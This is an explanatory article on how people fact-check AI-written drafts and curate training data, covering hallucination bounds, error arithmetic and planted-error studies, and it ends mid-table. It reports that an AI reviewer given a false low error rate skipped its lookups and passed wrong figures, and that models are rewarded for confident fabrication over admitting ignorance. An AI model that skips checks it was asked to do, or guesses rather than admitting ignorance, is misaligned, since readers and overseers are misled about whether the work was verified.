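# Human fact-checking of machine-written text: editing drafts and curating training data

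## Two points at which people check machine-written text

Machine-written text is prose that a computer program composes, such as a weather forecast, a product description, a summary of a patient's record or a chatbot's answer. Early commercial systems, in the 1990s, worked from data and rules written by programmers, so an engineer could usually trace a false sentence to bad data or a bad rule. Most machine-written text now comes from large language models, which are programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. Their output is almost always fluent but sometimes false. The usual term is hallucination, which here means generated content that is false or that the given source does not support.

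People can act against hallucinations either in a model's draft or earlier, in the examples the model learns from. In the seed-text workflow, a model writes a draft, called the seed text, and a human editor verifies, corrects and approves it before anyone uses it. In dataset curation, people work to make the training examples accurate, either by filtering (removing whole examples they judge wrong or unsupported) or by revision (rewriting an example so that its source supports everything in it). Because curation changes what the model learns, any benefit extends to everything the model writes later, whereas an editor's correction fixes one text.

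### Why fluent text can be false

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model assigns high probability to text like that in a very large collection. Most models learn this by predicting each word from the words before it. The result is called a base model. To write, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, without looking up any facts. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the base model with smaller sets of examples and with ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and, they hope, makes fewer false statements.

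Mistakes in the training text explain some of the false output. They cannot explain all of it, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved. Their argument begins with a task that is easier than writing, namely sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any base model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then test the sorter on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half errors picked at random. The share that it misclassifies puts a floor under the share of errors the model produces when it writes:

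error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. No pattern connects a name with a date, so a model can't tell the true date from the false ones if that birthday rarely appeared in its training text, and the lower bound on its error rate is high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every birthday in the text is correct.

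The proof concerns base models trained to reproduce the whole range of their training text. A program that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Post-training could in principle teach a model to give that answer more often where it is appropriate, and Kalai and colleagues largely blame its failure to do so on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

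*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators, the people developers pay to judge or rewrite examples, often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model that learns from their ratings can therefore score higher for a plausible fabrication than for admitting ignorance. Editors probably share this preference to some degree.

### Faithful to the source, wrong about the world

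Suppose a town's leaflet lists 1911 as the year its stone bridge opened, but the bridge opened in 1921. If a model using the leaflet as its source writes that the bridge opened in 1911, the sentence is faithful, meaning it contains only what the source supports, but it isn't factually accurate, meaning it doesn't match the world. If the model had written 1921 based on its training text, the sentence would be accurate but unfaithful.

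A person can check a draft's faithfulness by comparing it with the leaflet. To check its accuracy, they need a better source than the leaflet, and they have to know that one is needed. Even then, they are comparing one text with another. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) set out to judge statements against world knowledge rather than a single reference, but in practice they had to define world knowledge as the web documents that a search algorithm ranks as most relevant.

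Real errors often resemble the leaflet. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests language models on current Australian clinical policy. In July 2026, ten models answered its questions without being given the policy text. Of the 153 wrong answers that researchers could classify, 66% stated an Australian rule that was no longer in force, 22% stated another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that no rule contains. An editor who checked one of the outdated answers against an old guideline would find support for it. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes the same weakness in chatbots' answers to 22 everyday and civic questions. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

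The opposite mismatch, in which a model departs from its source, also has a known cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier experiments showing that a model deciding whether a statement follows from a passage may neglect the passage and rely on whether the statement appeared in its training data.

### The seed-text workflow, step by step

After the model generates a draft, an editor picks out the statements that could be wrong, looks them up, corrects any that are wrong, and approves the text for use. The editor may be a journalist, doctor, lawyer or volunteer, depending on the setting. Every new text has to be checked in the same way. Correcting a draft doesn't change the model, so if the model repeats an error in a later text, the editor has to correct it again.

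Looking things up sounds like one step and is really several. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, divided the checking and correcting of a chatbot's answer into eight:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, replacing "it" with "the bridge".
3. Set aside opinions and anything else that needs no check.
4. Gather evidence.
5. Decide whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, supports part of it, refutes it or has no bearing on it.
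6. Weigh the evidence, which may conflict, and decide whether the claim needs correction.
7. Edit or delete the false claims.
8. Put the answer back together.

Ten annotators, from master's students to professors, fact-checked 94 machine-written answers, which contained 661 claims worth checking. Software fetched five pieces of evidence for each claim. For 222 claims, about a third of the total, that evidence was inconclusive and the annotators had to search for more.

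Without software, checking a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half, and a 400-word answer took more than four hours. With a purpose-built tool, an answer of 50 to 150 words still took 15 to 30 minutes. Ordinary editing takes less time, because Wang and colleagues chose answers that were likely to be false and recorded a label at each stage, and an editor who knows the subject will skip most of that work. But finding and weighing evidence was the slowest part, and subject knowledge removes only some of it. An editor in a hurry can save the most time by not looking things up, and the approved text won't show that this step was skipped.

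### Dataset curation, step by step

Curation begins with collecting examples, often pairs of a source and a text someone wrote from it. Following researchers' instructions, annotators then judge whether each text is accurate. They remove or revise those that aren't, and developers train the model on what remains. This all happens before the model writes anything for a reader.

Suppose one training example pairs the leaflet with the sentence "The stone bridge, the town's best-loved landmark, opened in 1911", and the leaflet doesn't say that the bridge is the town's best-loved landmark. Filtering discards the whole example, including the part that the leaflet supports. Revision deletes only the unsupported phrase, which takes longer but saves the example. Annotators revised examples in this way for two datasets, ToTTo and FaithDial. Neither method corrects the date, which is wrong in the leaflet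 itself. Annotators who check the sentence only against the leaflet will accept 1911, and the model will be trained on a statement that is faithful to its source but false.

Whether an example is worth revising depends partly on the kind of error. Mishra and colleagues trained 20 students to mark false or unverifiable passages in chatbots' answers, name the type of error and suggest a correction. They were building a test set rather than training data, but the judgement involved is much the same. Changing a few words usually fixes a wrong name or date, or a wrong verb between two correct names. An invented entity, or a private detail that no source can confirm, has no true version to replace it with, so the only sound edit is to delete it.

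People do this work once per dataset, however many texts the model later writes, and other developers can train new models on the same examples. But facts change, so a dataset that was accurate when annotators finished it can become outdated, as the superseded Australian rules did. Nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus either, so hand correction is practical only for the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining or for one task, and software has to filter the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make some errors even if its training text were flawless, so perfect filtering would not prevent them.

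### What gets past the checker

The detection rate is the share of errors in a text that a reviewer finds. An editor who finds seven of the ten errors in a draft has a detection rate of 70%. The other three are residual errors, meaning errors still present after human review or curation. Residual errors in an edited draft mislead its readers. If they are in a training set, the model is trained to imitate them, though perhaps only weakly, since one bad example among thousands may have no visible effect.

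Some errors remain because they are hard to find, and others because nobody checked, probably because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Better models may make this bias worse, since an editor who has looked up nineteen facts in a row and found them all correct has some reason to accept the twentieth without checking it.

An editor can also introduce an error through the prompt. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots questions about the day's news. Models that answered 88% to 96% of well-formed questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% correctly when the question contained a subtle false premise, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. A journalist who misremembers a detail when asking for a draft may get the mistake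 back in confident prose and then have trouble noticing it.

### How often current models err, and what else catches errors

Error rates for the models of 2026 vary with the task. In their main test, run in February, Suzgun and colleagues gave six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. The chatbots averaged 88.1%, and the best reached 95.6%. Scores fell by 16% to 17% on average when the chatbots had to answer without options. In real ChatGPT conversations with browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 4.5% of claims by the reasoning version of GPT-5, its main model of 2025, were incorrect, and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major error. Results are far worse on harder material. On *HalluHard* (2026), a set of 950 extended conversations on law, medicine, research and coding, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of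 cases with web search and 60% without.

Newer models make fewer factual errors but are still far from perfect. OpenAI reports in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced, on prompts chosen because they tend to provoke such errors. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right on every attempt. An editor in late 2026 can therefore expect most drafts on familiar subjects to be mostly right, with errors too sparse to find by sampling a few sentences.

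Human checking also has three alternatives. The first is retrieval, in which the system searches for documents and the model writes from what it finds. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, switching search off reduced the chatbots' accuracy by 31% to 46%, and with search on, over 70% of the remaining errors came from finding the wrong source or none at all. The second is training models to abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, lists Google's Gemini 4 as having the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, at 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a model that gets 60 questions in 100 right, 2 wrong and declines 38 has a rate of 5%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest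 accuracy, at 79%. The third alternative is the automated fact-checker, a program that splits a draft into claims, searches for evidence and judges each claim. In 2023 the best one that Wang and colleagues tried had an F1 score of only 0.63 at spotting false claims, where 1 means finding every false claim and raising no false alarms. By August 2026 OpenAI was using a language model with web access to count the factual errors in its own models' answers.

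## What theory says about reviewing drafts and cleaning data

Arithmetic alone can estimate how many errors an editor is likely to leave in a draft and how long it is worth looking for them. For training data, the main results concern errors that a model would make even if annotators had removed every false statement from its training text.

### The chance that a reviewed draft has no errors

Suppose a draft makes n factual claims, each false with probability p, and an editor with detection rate s corrects every error they find. Any one claim is then still false after review with probability p(1 − s). If the errors are independent of one another, and the catches are too, the chance that the approved text has no errors at all is

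(1 − p(1 − s))^n

If a draft makes 40 claims and the error rate is 5%, close to the 4.5% that OpenAI measured for GPT-5's reasoning version, it will contain two errors on average. Only 13% of such drafts will have no errors. An editor who catches two thirds of the errors raises the error-free share to 51%, so nearly half the approved drafts still contain an error. A second editor of the same skill, working independently, catches two thirds of what the first one missed, which raises the share to 80%. A single editor would need to catch about 97% of errors to give a draft a 95% chance of being error-free. Planted-error studies, in which researchers insert known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch, measure how close people come to that rate.

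Length matters because n is an exponent. Doubling the text to 80 claims squares the chance that no errors remain, so 51% becomes 26%. The error rate and the miss rate matter equally, since only their product appears in the formula. An unreviewed draft from a model that makes a third as many errors has the same chance of being error-free as a draft from the original model after an editor catches two thirds of the errors. But automation bias may grow as models improve, so lowering p can also lower s.

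Real errors aren't independent, because one misread source can produce several false claims in the same draft while other drafts have none. If half of all drafts had an error rate of 10% and the other half had no errors, the average would still be 5%, but about 51% of drafts would be clean before review, compared with 13% under independence. Assuming independence therefore makes the formula too pessimistic, but it also assumes that editors never introduce errors, which is too optimistic.

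### Second editors and spot checks

The 80% figure also assumes that the two editors detect errors independently. In the extreme case, two thirds of errors are so obvious that every editor finds them, and the rest are so well hidden that nobody does. Each editor still finds two thirds of the errors, but the second finds nothing the first missed, so the chance stays at 51%.

A milder case is probably closer to ordinary editing. Suppose half the errors are easy, so that every editor catches them, and half are hard, so that each editor catches them with probability one third. The average detection rate is again two thirds. Two editors both miss a hard error with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so they miss 2/9 of all errors. Independent editors would miss only 1/9. If s is the average detection rate, the chance that both editors miss an error is (1 − s)² plus the variance of the miss rate across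 errors, so the more errors differ in difficulty, the less a second editor adds. The table gives the chance of an error-free text when each editor has a detection rate of two thirds.

| Review | 40 claims, 5% false | 80 claims, 5% false | 40 claims, 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 67% |
| One editor | 51% | 26% | 87% |
| Two editors, half the errors hard | 64% | 41% | 91% |
| Two independent editors | 80% | 64% | 96% |

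Reaching 95% in the 40-claim example takes four independent editors, or eight if half the errors are hard. One reason editors miss the same errors is that they use the same sources. If they check only against the town leaflet, they will all accept its wrong date for the bridge, however many of them there are. Giving the second editor a different source should therefore help more than asking for a second reading against the same one.

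Editers who are short of time may check only some of the claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models this as a random sample and examines how far a reader should trust a text that passes. Suppose a 40-claim draft contains two errors and an editor checks ten claims perfectly. The draft passes if both errors fall outside the sample, which happens 56% of the time. If half of all drafts are clean and half contain two errors, a pass raises the reader's confidence that a draft is clean only from 50% to 64%. The editor would have to check 31 of the 40 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two errors. A 400-claim text with two errors would pass a ten-claim check 95% of the time. Spot checks are therefore weak evidence when errors are rare, though an editor who knows which claims are likely to be wrong can do better than a random sample.

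### How much checking is worth the time

So far the detection rate has been a fixed number, but an editor can usually raise it by looking for longer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible editor should look. In this model a draft contains one error that matters, with probability q, or none. (This is a probability per draft, so it corresponds to 87% in the 40-claim example, and the model suits shorter or cleaner texts better.) If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

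1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Early minutes of checking therefore achieve more than later ones. A found error takes R minutes to repair. A missed one costs c minutes later on, often for someone other than the editor. The editor chooses V to keep the expected total as low as possible.

Checking a draft is worth the time only if q, the chance that it contains an error, is above a threshold, q† = κ/(c − R), and the editor should then check for κ ln(q/q†) minutes. In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it is missed, so the threshold is 0.85%. If one draft in ten is wrong, the editor should spend about 12 minutes on each and will find 92% of the errors. If one in fifty is wrong, the editor should spend about four minutes on each and will find 58%.

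In both cases 0.85% of the approved drafts still contain an error. Until a model is good enough to use unchecked, improving it makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the share of approved drafts with an error, because the editor rationally checks less. A falling detection rate is therefore not proof of automation bias. Making errors quicker to find does improve quality. If clear references to sources halved κ, the threshold in the example and the share of approved drafts with an error would both fall to about 0.42%. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the detection curve. Lijo found that with other curves, the share of errors getting through drifts as the model improves.

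Review also limits how much time a model can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experts need an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. Even if a model produced perfect drafts instantly, an expert who reviewed them all could work at most 3.7 times faster.

The choice is simpler when an editor must check everything or nothing. In one of Lijo's cases, nine lookups of three minutes each cover every figure in the draft, and an error that escapes wastes ten hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, while skipping it loses an expected 600 minutes multiplied by the chance that the draft is wrong. The two are equal when that chance is 27/600, or 4.5%, so a full check saves time on average only above that rate. At an error rate of 10%, skipping the check would save 27 minutes but lose an expected 60. The 4.5% threshold is higher than 0.85% partly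 because the editor can't stop after a quick look and partly because the numbers for finding an error differ.

An editor who over-trusts a model acts on an error rate lower than the true one, and so checks less and lets more errors through, whatever the shape of the detection curve. In the example with the 0.85% threshold, suppose more than 8.5% of drafts are wrong and the editor believes the rate is a tenth of what it is. The editor saves about 12 minutes a draft, but errors get through ten times as often, in 8.5% of approved drafts. After counting the time spent dealing with those errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes a draft. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes a draft, so an editor who is unsure about a model should lean towards suspicion. An employer who records only editing time will see the 12 minutes saved and may reward the over-trusting editor.

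The same accounting works for people if someone has measured both their speed and their errors. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that the model saved time overall on this task only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. Over-trust could explain the result, but consultants who thought little was at stake would have behaved in much the same way, and the published data can't separate the two explanations.

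### Tests of the checking model, on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model in 540 sessions. All of the reviewers were AI models, so the results are not evidence about how people check. The main reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short financial briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. The accounts were newer than the models' training data, so the reviewer could not have learned the figures in training. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some briefs, such as a number from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The prompt counted each lookup as three minutes and each error as ten hours.

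When Lijo limited the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The early lookups achieved more than the later ones, which is consistent with the model. With no limit, and with the true error rate in the prompt, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but 96% of reviews used either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews. It checked everything in 54% of reviews at 5%, where a full check is only just worthwhile, and in all of them from 10% upwards. This is close to the simple 4.5% rule and quite unlike the gradual increase in the optimal solution.

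To produce over-trust, Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, none did. By the time values set in the prompt, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to errors worth 135 minutes. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

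The reviewer corrected the planted error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all 16 missed errors came from reviews without such a lookup. These tests can't show whether people behave similarly, but if they do, making sure that editors look things up will help more than asking them to be more sceptical. The reviewer also had advantages that editors rarely have. Its prompt included an error rate and the loss from a mistake, and doing every lookup was certain to expose any error.

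One result counts against routine review. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. The reviewer had nothing to correct, but adding it made the work 2.2 times as expensive and 3.2 times as slow as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. If the 140 briefs count as independent, they show with 95% confidence that the drafter's error rate is below 2.1%, so at these prices an editor could reasonably stop checking. Showing that the rate was below 4.5% would have taken about 67 error-free briefs, and showing that it was below 0.85% would take 352. An editor therefore has to check many drafts before stopping is justified, and the result holds only for that kind of task.

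### Why error-free training data still leaves errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023) first proved, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that base models would still make some errors even if annotators cleaned the training data perfectly.

Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Whether 572 is less than 120,523 isn't arbitrary in this sense, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to a pair it has never seen. The result also concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability appear, on average, about as often in the kind of text it learned from. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction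 of text.

Some facts won't be in the training text, however large it is. Nobody can count those directly, but the facts that appear exactly once give a good estimate. Suppose five of ten birthday statements are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two are about little-known people who appear once each. If one statement is set aside at random, the chance that the other nine don't mention its subject is two in ten, because only two of the statements are about someone who appears once. The next birthday statement should therefore have roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and *Answer or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof of the general version.

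A calibrated model must write about people whose birthdays are missing from its training data roughly as often as those people appear in its source text. It can only guess their birthdays, so nearly all the dates it gives will be wrong.

### The singleton rate and the bound

In the version that Kalai and colleagues published in 2025, a question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, not counting "I don't know" as an answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the total number of training examples, including repeats. In the birthday example it is 2/10, or 20%. Their bound for arbitrary facts, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

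error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ is the calibration error described earlier.

The proof assumes that every question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is drawn at random, independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that all the training examples are true, that their questions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that the error rate is averaged over questions from that same distribution. Real text breaks most of these conditions, but this does not always lower the error rate. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be written in many ways or when the training text contains mistakes.

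Suppose a developer has 100 million true statements about birthdays, of which 20 million concern people who appear only once, giving a singleton rate of 20%. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a well-calibrated base model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, with an error rate no higher than 20.1% in this example. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%, because the third term is much larger. The rule of thumb that the error rate is at least the singleton rate therefore works only for very large datasets.

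Kalai and Vempala's original proof did not include questions or the option of saying "I don't know", and it needed a different assumption, that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) divides the proof's implications into whether a calibrated model must hallucinate at all and how often it must. The equal-likelihood assumption is doubtful in fields where some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a band of plausible but unproven conjectures. If half of these are true, a model that proposes them makes one discovery for every false statement. In the paper's experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models trained on data with more facts that appeared only once made more correct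 predictions about new cases. Removing rare facts to reduce hallucination could therefore also reduce these correct predictions.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between singletons and errors. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. The models chose each item based only on the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0% to 100%, the rate of false output rose from almost zero to about 50%. It didn't reach 100% because calibration error also rose, and the bound subtracts it. They found the same upward trend in language models trained further on short biographies. They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false output by up to 40%, by making the models less well calibrated.

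That finding complicates dataset curation. Developers routinely remove duplicates from training text, which leaves more facts appearing only once. Filtering could have the same side effect. If a fact appears in two examples and an annotator discards one because of an unrelated error, the fact then appears only once. Correcting the error instead would keep both copies. None of these studies tested this effect, and it may be small.

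Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that including many examples of "I don't know" in clean training text would not remove the minimum either. Cleaning still helps, because errors that a model copies from its training text add to that minimum.

The minimum doesn't apply everywhere, though. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear repeatedly in its training text. Most published articles are mentioned in several places, so they conclude that models must make up references for other reasons. They also know of no statistical argument that a model must contradict a source it has been given, because in principle someone could compare the output with the source and discard the mismatches. The proofs therefore limit how much clean data can improve factual accuracy from memory,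 but not how much it can improve faithfulness to a given source.

### The reply that a model can abstain

None of this makes hallucination inevitable after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids it by answering only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The system isn't calibrated in their sense, because it doesn't reproduce the range of its training text, but developers don't need to preserve calibration after pretraining.

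Abstaining reduces the number of useful answers a model gives, a trade-off that *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) analyses in theory. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference description for 38.8% of entities. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often when it lacked the answer. In this comparison, Llama's extra caution seems to have lost almost no useful answers. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which would make them poor drafting tools for that material.

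Tests do little to encourage the useful kind of abstention. Of the ten widely used ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. The effect shows up in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, though o4-mini is wrong almost three times as often. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51.

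Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is three points, so a model that is exactly 75% likely to be right gains nothing on average by answering, and a less certain one does better to decline. In 2026 they tried to reduce errors in four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by having each model answer a question twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so their scores on an ordinary accuracy test would fall. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing useful still scores better by guessing than by declining.

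In the setting of *Answer or Abstain*, when the threshold is at least one half, a learner that never answers wrongly can achieve the best possible worst-case score. It still loses points for what the training data left out, because abstaining doesn't supply the missing facts. For an editor, though, a gap in a draft is much better than an error, because the gap is easy to see, while a plausible false date looks like a true one until someone checks it.

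### How much text people could check

At 250 words a minute, reading ten trillion words takes 40 billion minutes. That is about 330,000 working years of 2,000 hours each, not counting time to look anything up.

Some developers train on more than ten trillion words. They usually count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average roughly three quarters of an English word. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, or about 27 trillion words, which one person would need 900,000 working years to read. Checking is far slower than reading. Wang and colleagues' annotators needed an hour and a half per 120 words without software, and at that rate ten trillion words would take more than 60 million working years.

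The smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining are more practical to check. One person could read 10,000 examples of 100 words each in under two weeks. Wang and colleagues measured checking times of 15 to 30 minutes per example with a purpose-built tool. At that rate, checking all 10,000 would take one person 2,500 to 5,000 hours, or up to two and a half working years. A small team could do it in a few months.

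Suppose a service using the seed-text workflow produced a million drafts a day and each took 15 minutes to check. The service would need about 31,000 editors working eight-hour days. Ten times as many drafts would need ten times as many editors, unless the error rate fell far enough for editors to skip some checks.

People can still help with a pretraining corpus by checking the software that filters it. If annotators examine 300 examples chosen at random from the filtered text and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the examples contain an error they would have recognised. The sample needn't grow with the corpus, so the check takes days, whereas reading the whole corpus would take millennia. But the check doesn't locate the remaining errors. If a corpus of ten trillion words were divided into 100-word examples, an error rate of just under 1% would leave almost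 a billion faulty examples.

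## Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch

The calculations above assumed that an editor catches two thirds of the errors in a draft. Researchers can't check this rate on ordinary drafts, because they can't count errors that every reviewer misses. Planted-error studies avoid this problem, because the researchers know which errors they put in.

### How researchers plant errors and score catches

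Researchers can plant an error simply by changing a number. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, took machine-written reports of basketball games and changed a number by no more than two. Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024), in *GENAUDIT*, had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, write errors into news summaries. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, started from a list of 62 kinds of flaw in psychology papers, including statistical mistakes and weak claims about causes, and planted 100 errors in ten papers.

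Some of Litvak's errors are omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. An omission can do as much harm as a hallucination, even if every remaining sentence is true. A reply to a patient with chest pain may contain no false statement but fail to tell them to go to hospital.

Omissions are harder to plant than wrong statements. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from notes of medical consultations and found that 32% of the facts they could have removed appeared in more than one place. When they tried to delete every trace of a fact, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

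Studies also differ in whether reviewers are told to look for errors. Krishna and colleagues asked people to find as many errors as they could. Other researchers give reviewers an ordinary job, such as getting a reply ready to send, and then check whether the errors are gone. The ordinary job is closer to the seed-text workflow, and it probably gives lower detection rates because people look harder when they know there are errors to find.

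The scoring rule also affects the result. Krishna and colleagues counted the wrong words that a reviewer marked. If researchers only check whether an error is still in the finished text, an editor who cuts a sentence for being dull gets credit for catching a false date in it. If reviewers only have to say whether a text contains an error, someone who rejects every text will have a detection rate of 100%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of error-free texts that the same reviewer flags.

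### Planted errors compared with natural ones

Several things make planted errors easier to find than natural ones. Researchers need errors that are beyond dispute, so they tend to avoid borderline cases. An inserted sentence may clash with the text around it. Experiments also contain far more errors than ordinary work, which keeps reviewers alert. Krishna and colleagues added errors to GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries because only 1.1% of the words were wrong to begin with, too few to measure anything reliably.

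Other features make planted errors harder to catch. Litvak replaced the first set of errors with a subtler one because the originals were so basic that the AI systems under test found nearly all of them. A detection rate from the second set partly reflects that choice. Random number swaps may also be unusually hard to catch. When a model misreads a source, it may produce several related errors that make each other easier to notice, while a rebound count that is off by one contradicts nothing else in the report.

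The supposedly clean text can also contain errors that the researchers didn't plant. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models flagged at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. No person confirmed these counts, so they are probably too high. But a reviewer who finds a real error that wasn't planted will usually get no credit for it, and it may even be counted as a false alarm.

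Studies that plant errors in texts are better for comparing two ways of checking the same texts than for predicting what share of errors an editor will catch at work.

### How many errors people catch

Biro and colleagues published the study closest to the seed-text workflow in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors edited the drafts as they saw fit, and the researchers checked whether the doctors had removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

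On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. These results are consistent with automation bias, but the doctors may not have known some of the facts. Under the residual-error formula, if reviewers catch one third of errors instead of two thirds, the chance that a 40-claim draft with a 5% error rate has no errors left after review falls from 51% to 26%.

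Fox and colleagues collected this and other published figures for human reviewers. In MEDEC, a test built from clinical texts containing wrong statements, two doctors said whether each text had an error. Bedi and colleagues (2026) had clinicians look for omissions with the source document beside them. Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 radiologists could spot missing words that were noticeable from the report alone. The table also includes the participants in Krishna and colleagues' study who worked without software.

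| Study | Reviewers | Type of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors editing replies | Wrong statements | Caught about a quarter to a third |
| Biro and colleagues | The same 20 doctors | Omissions | Caught about a quarter to a third |
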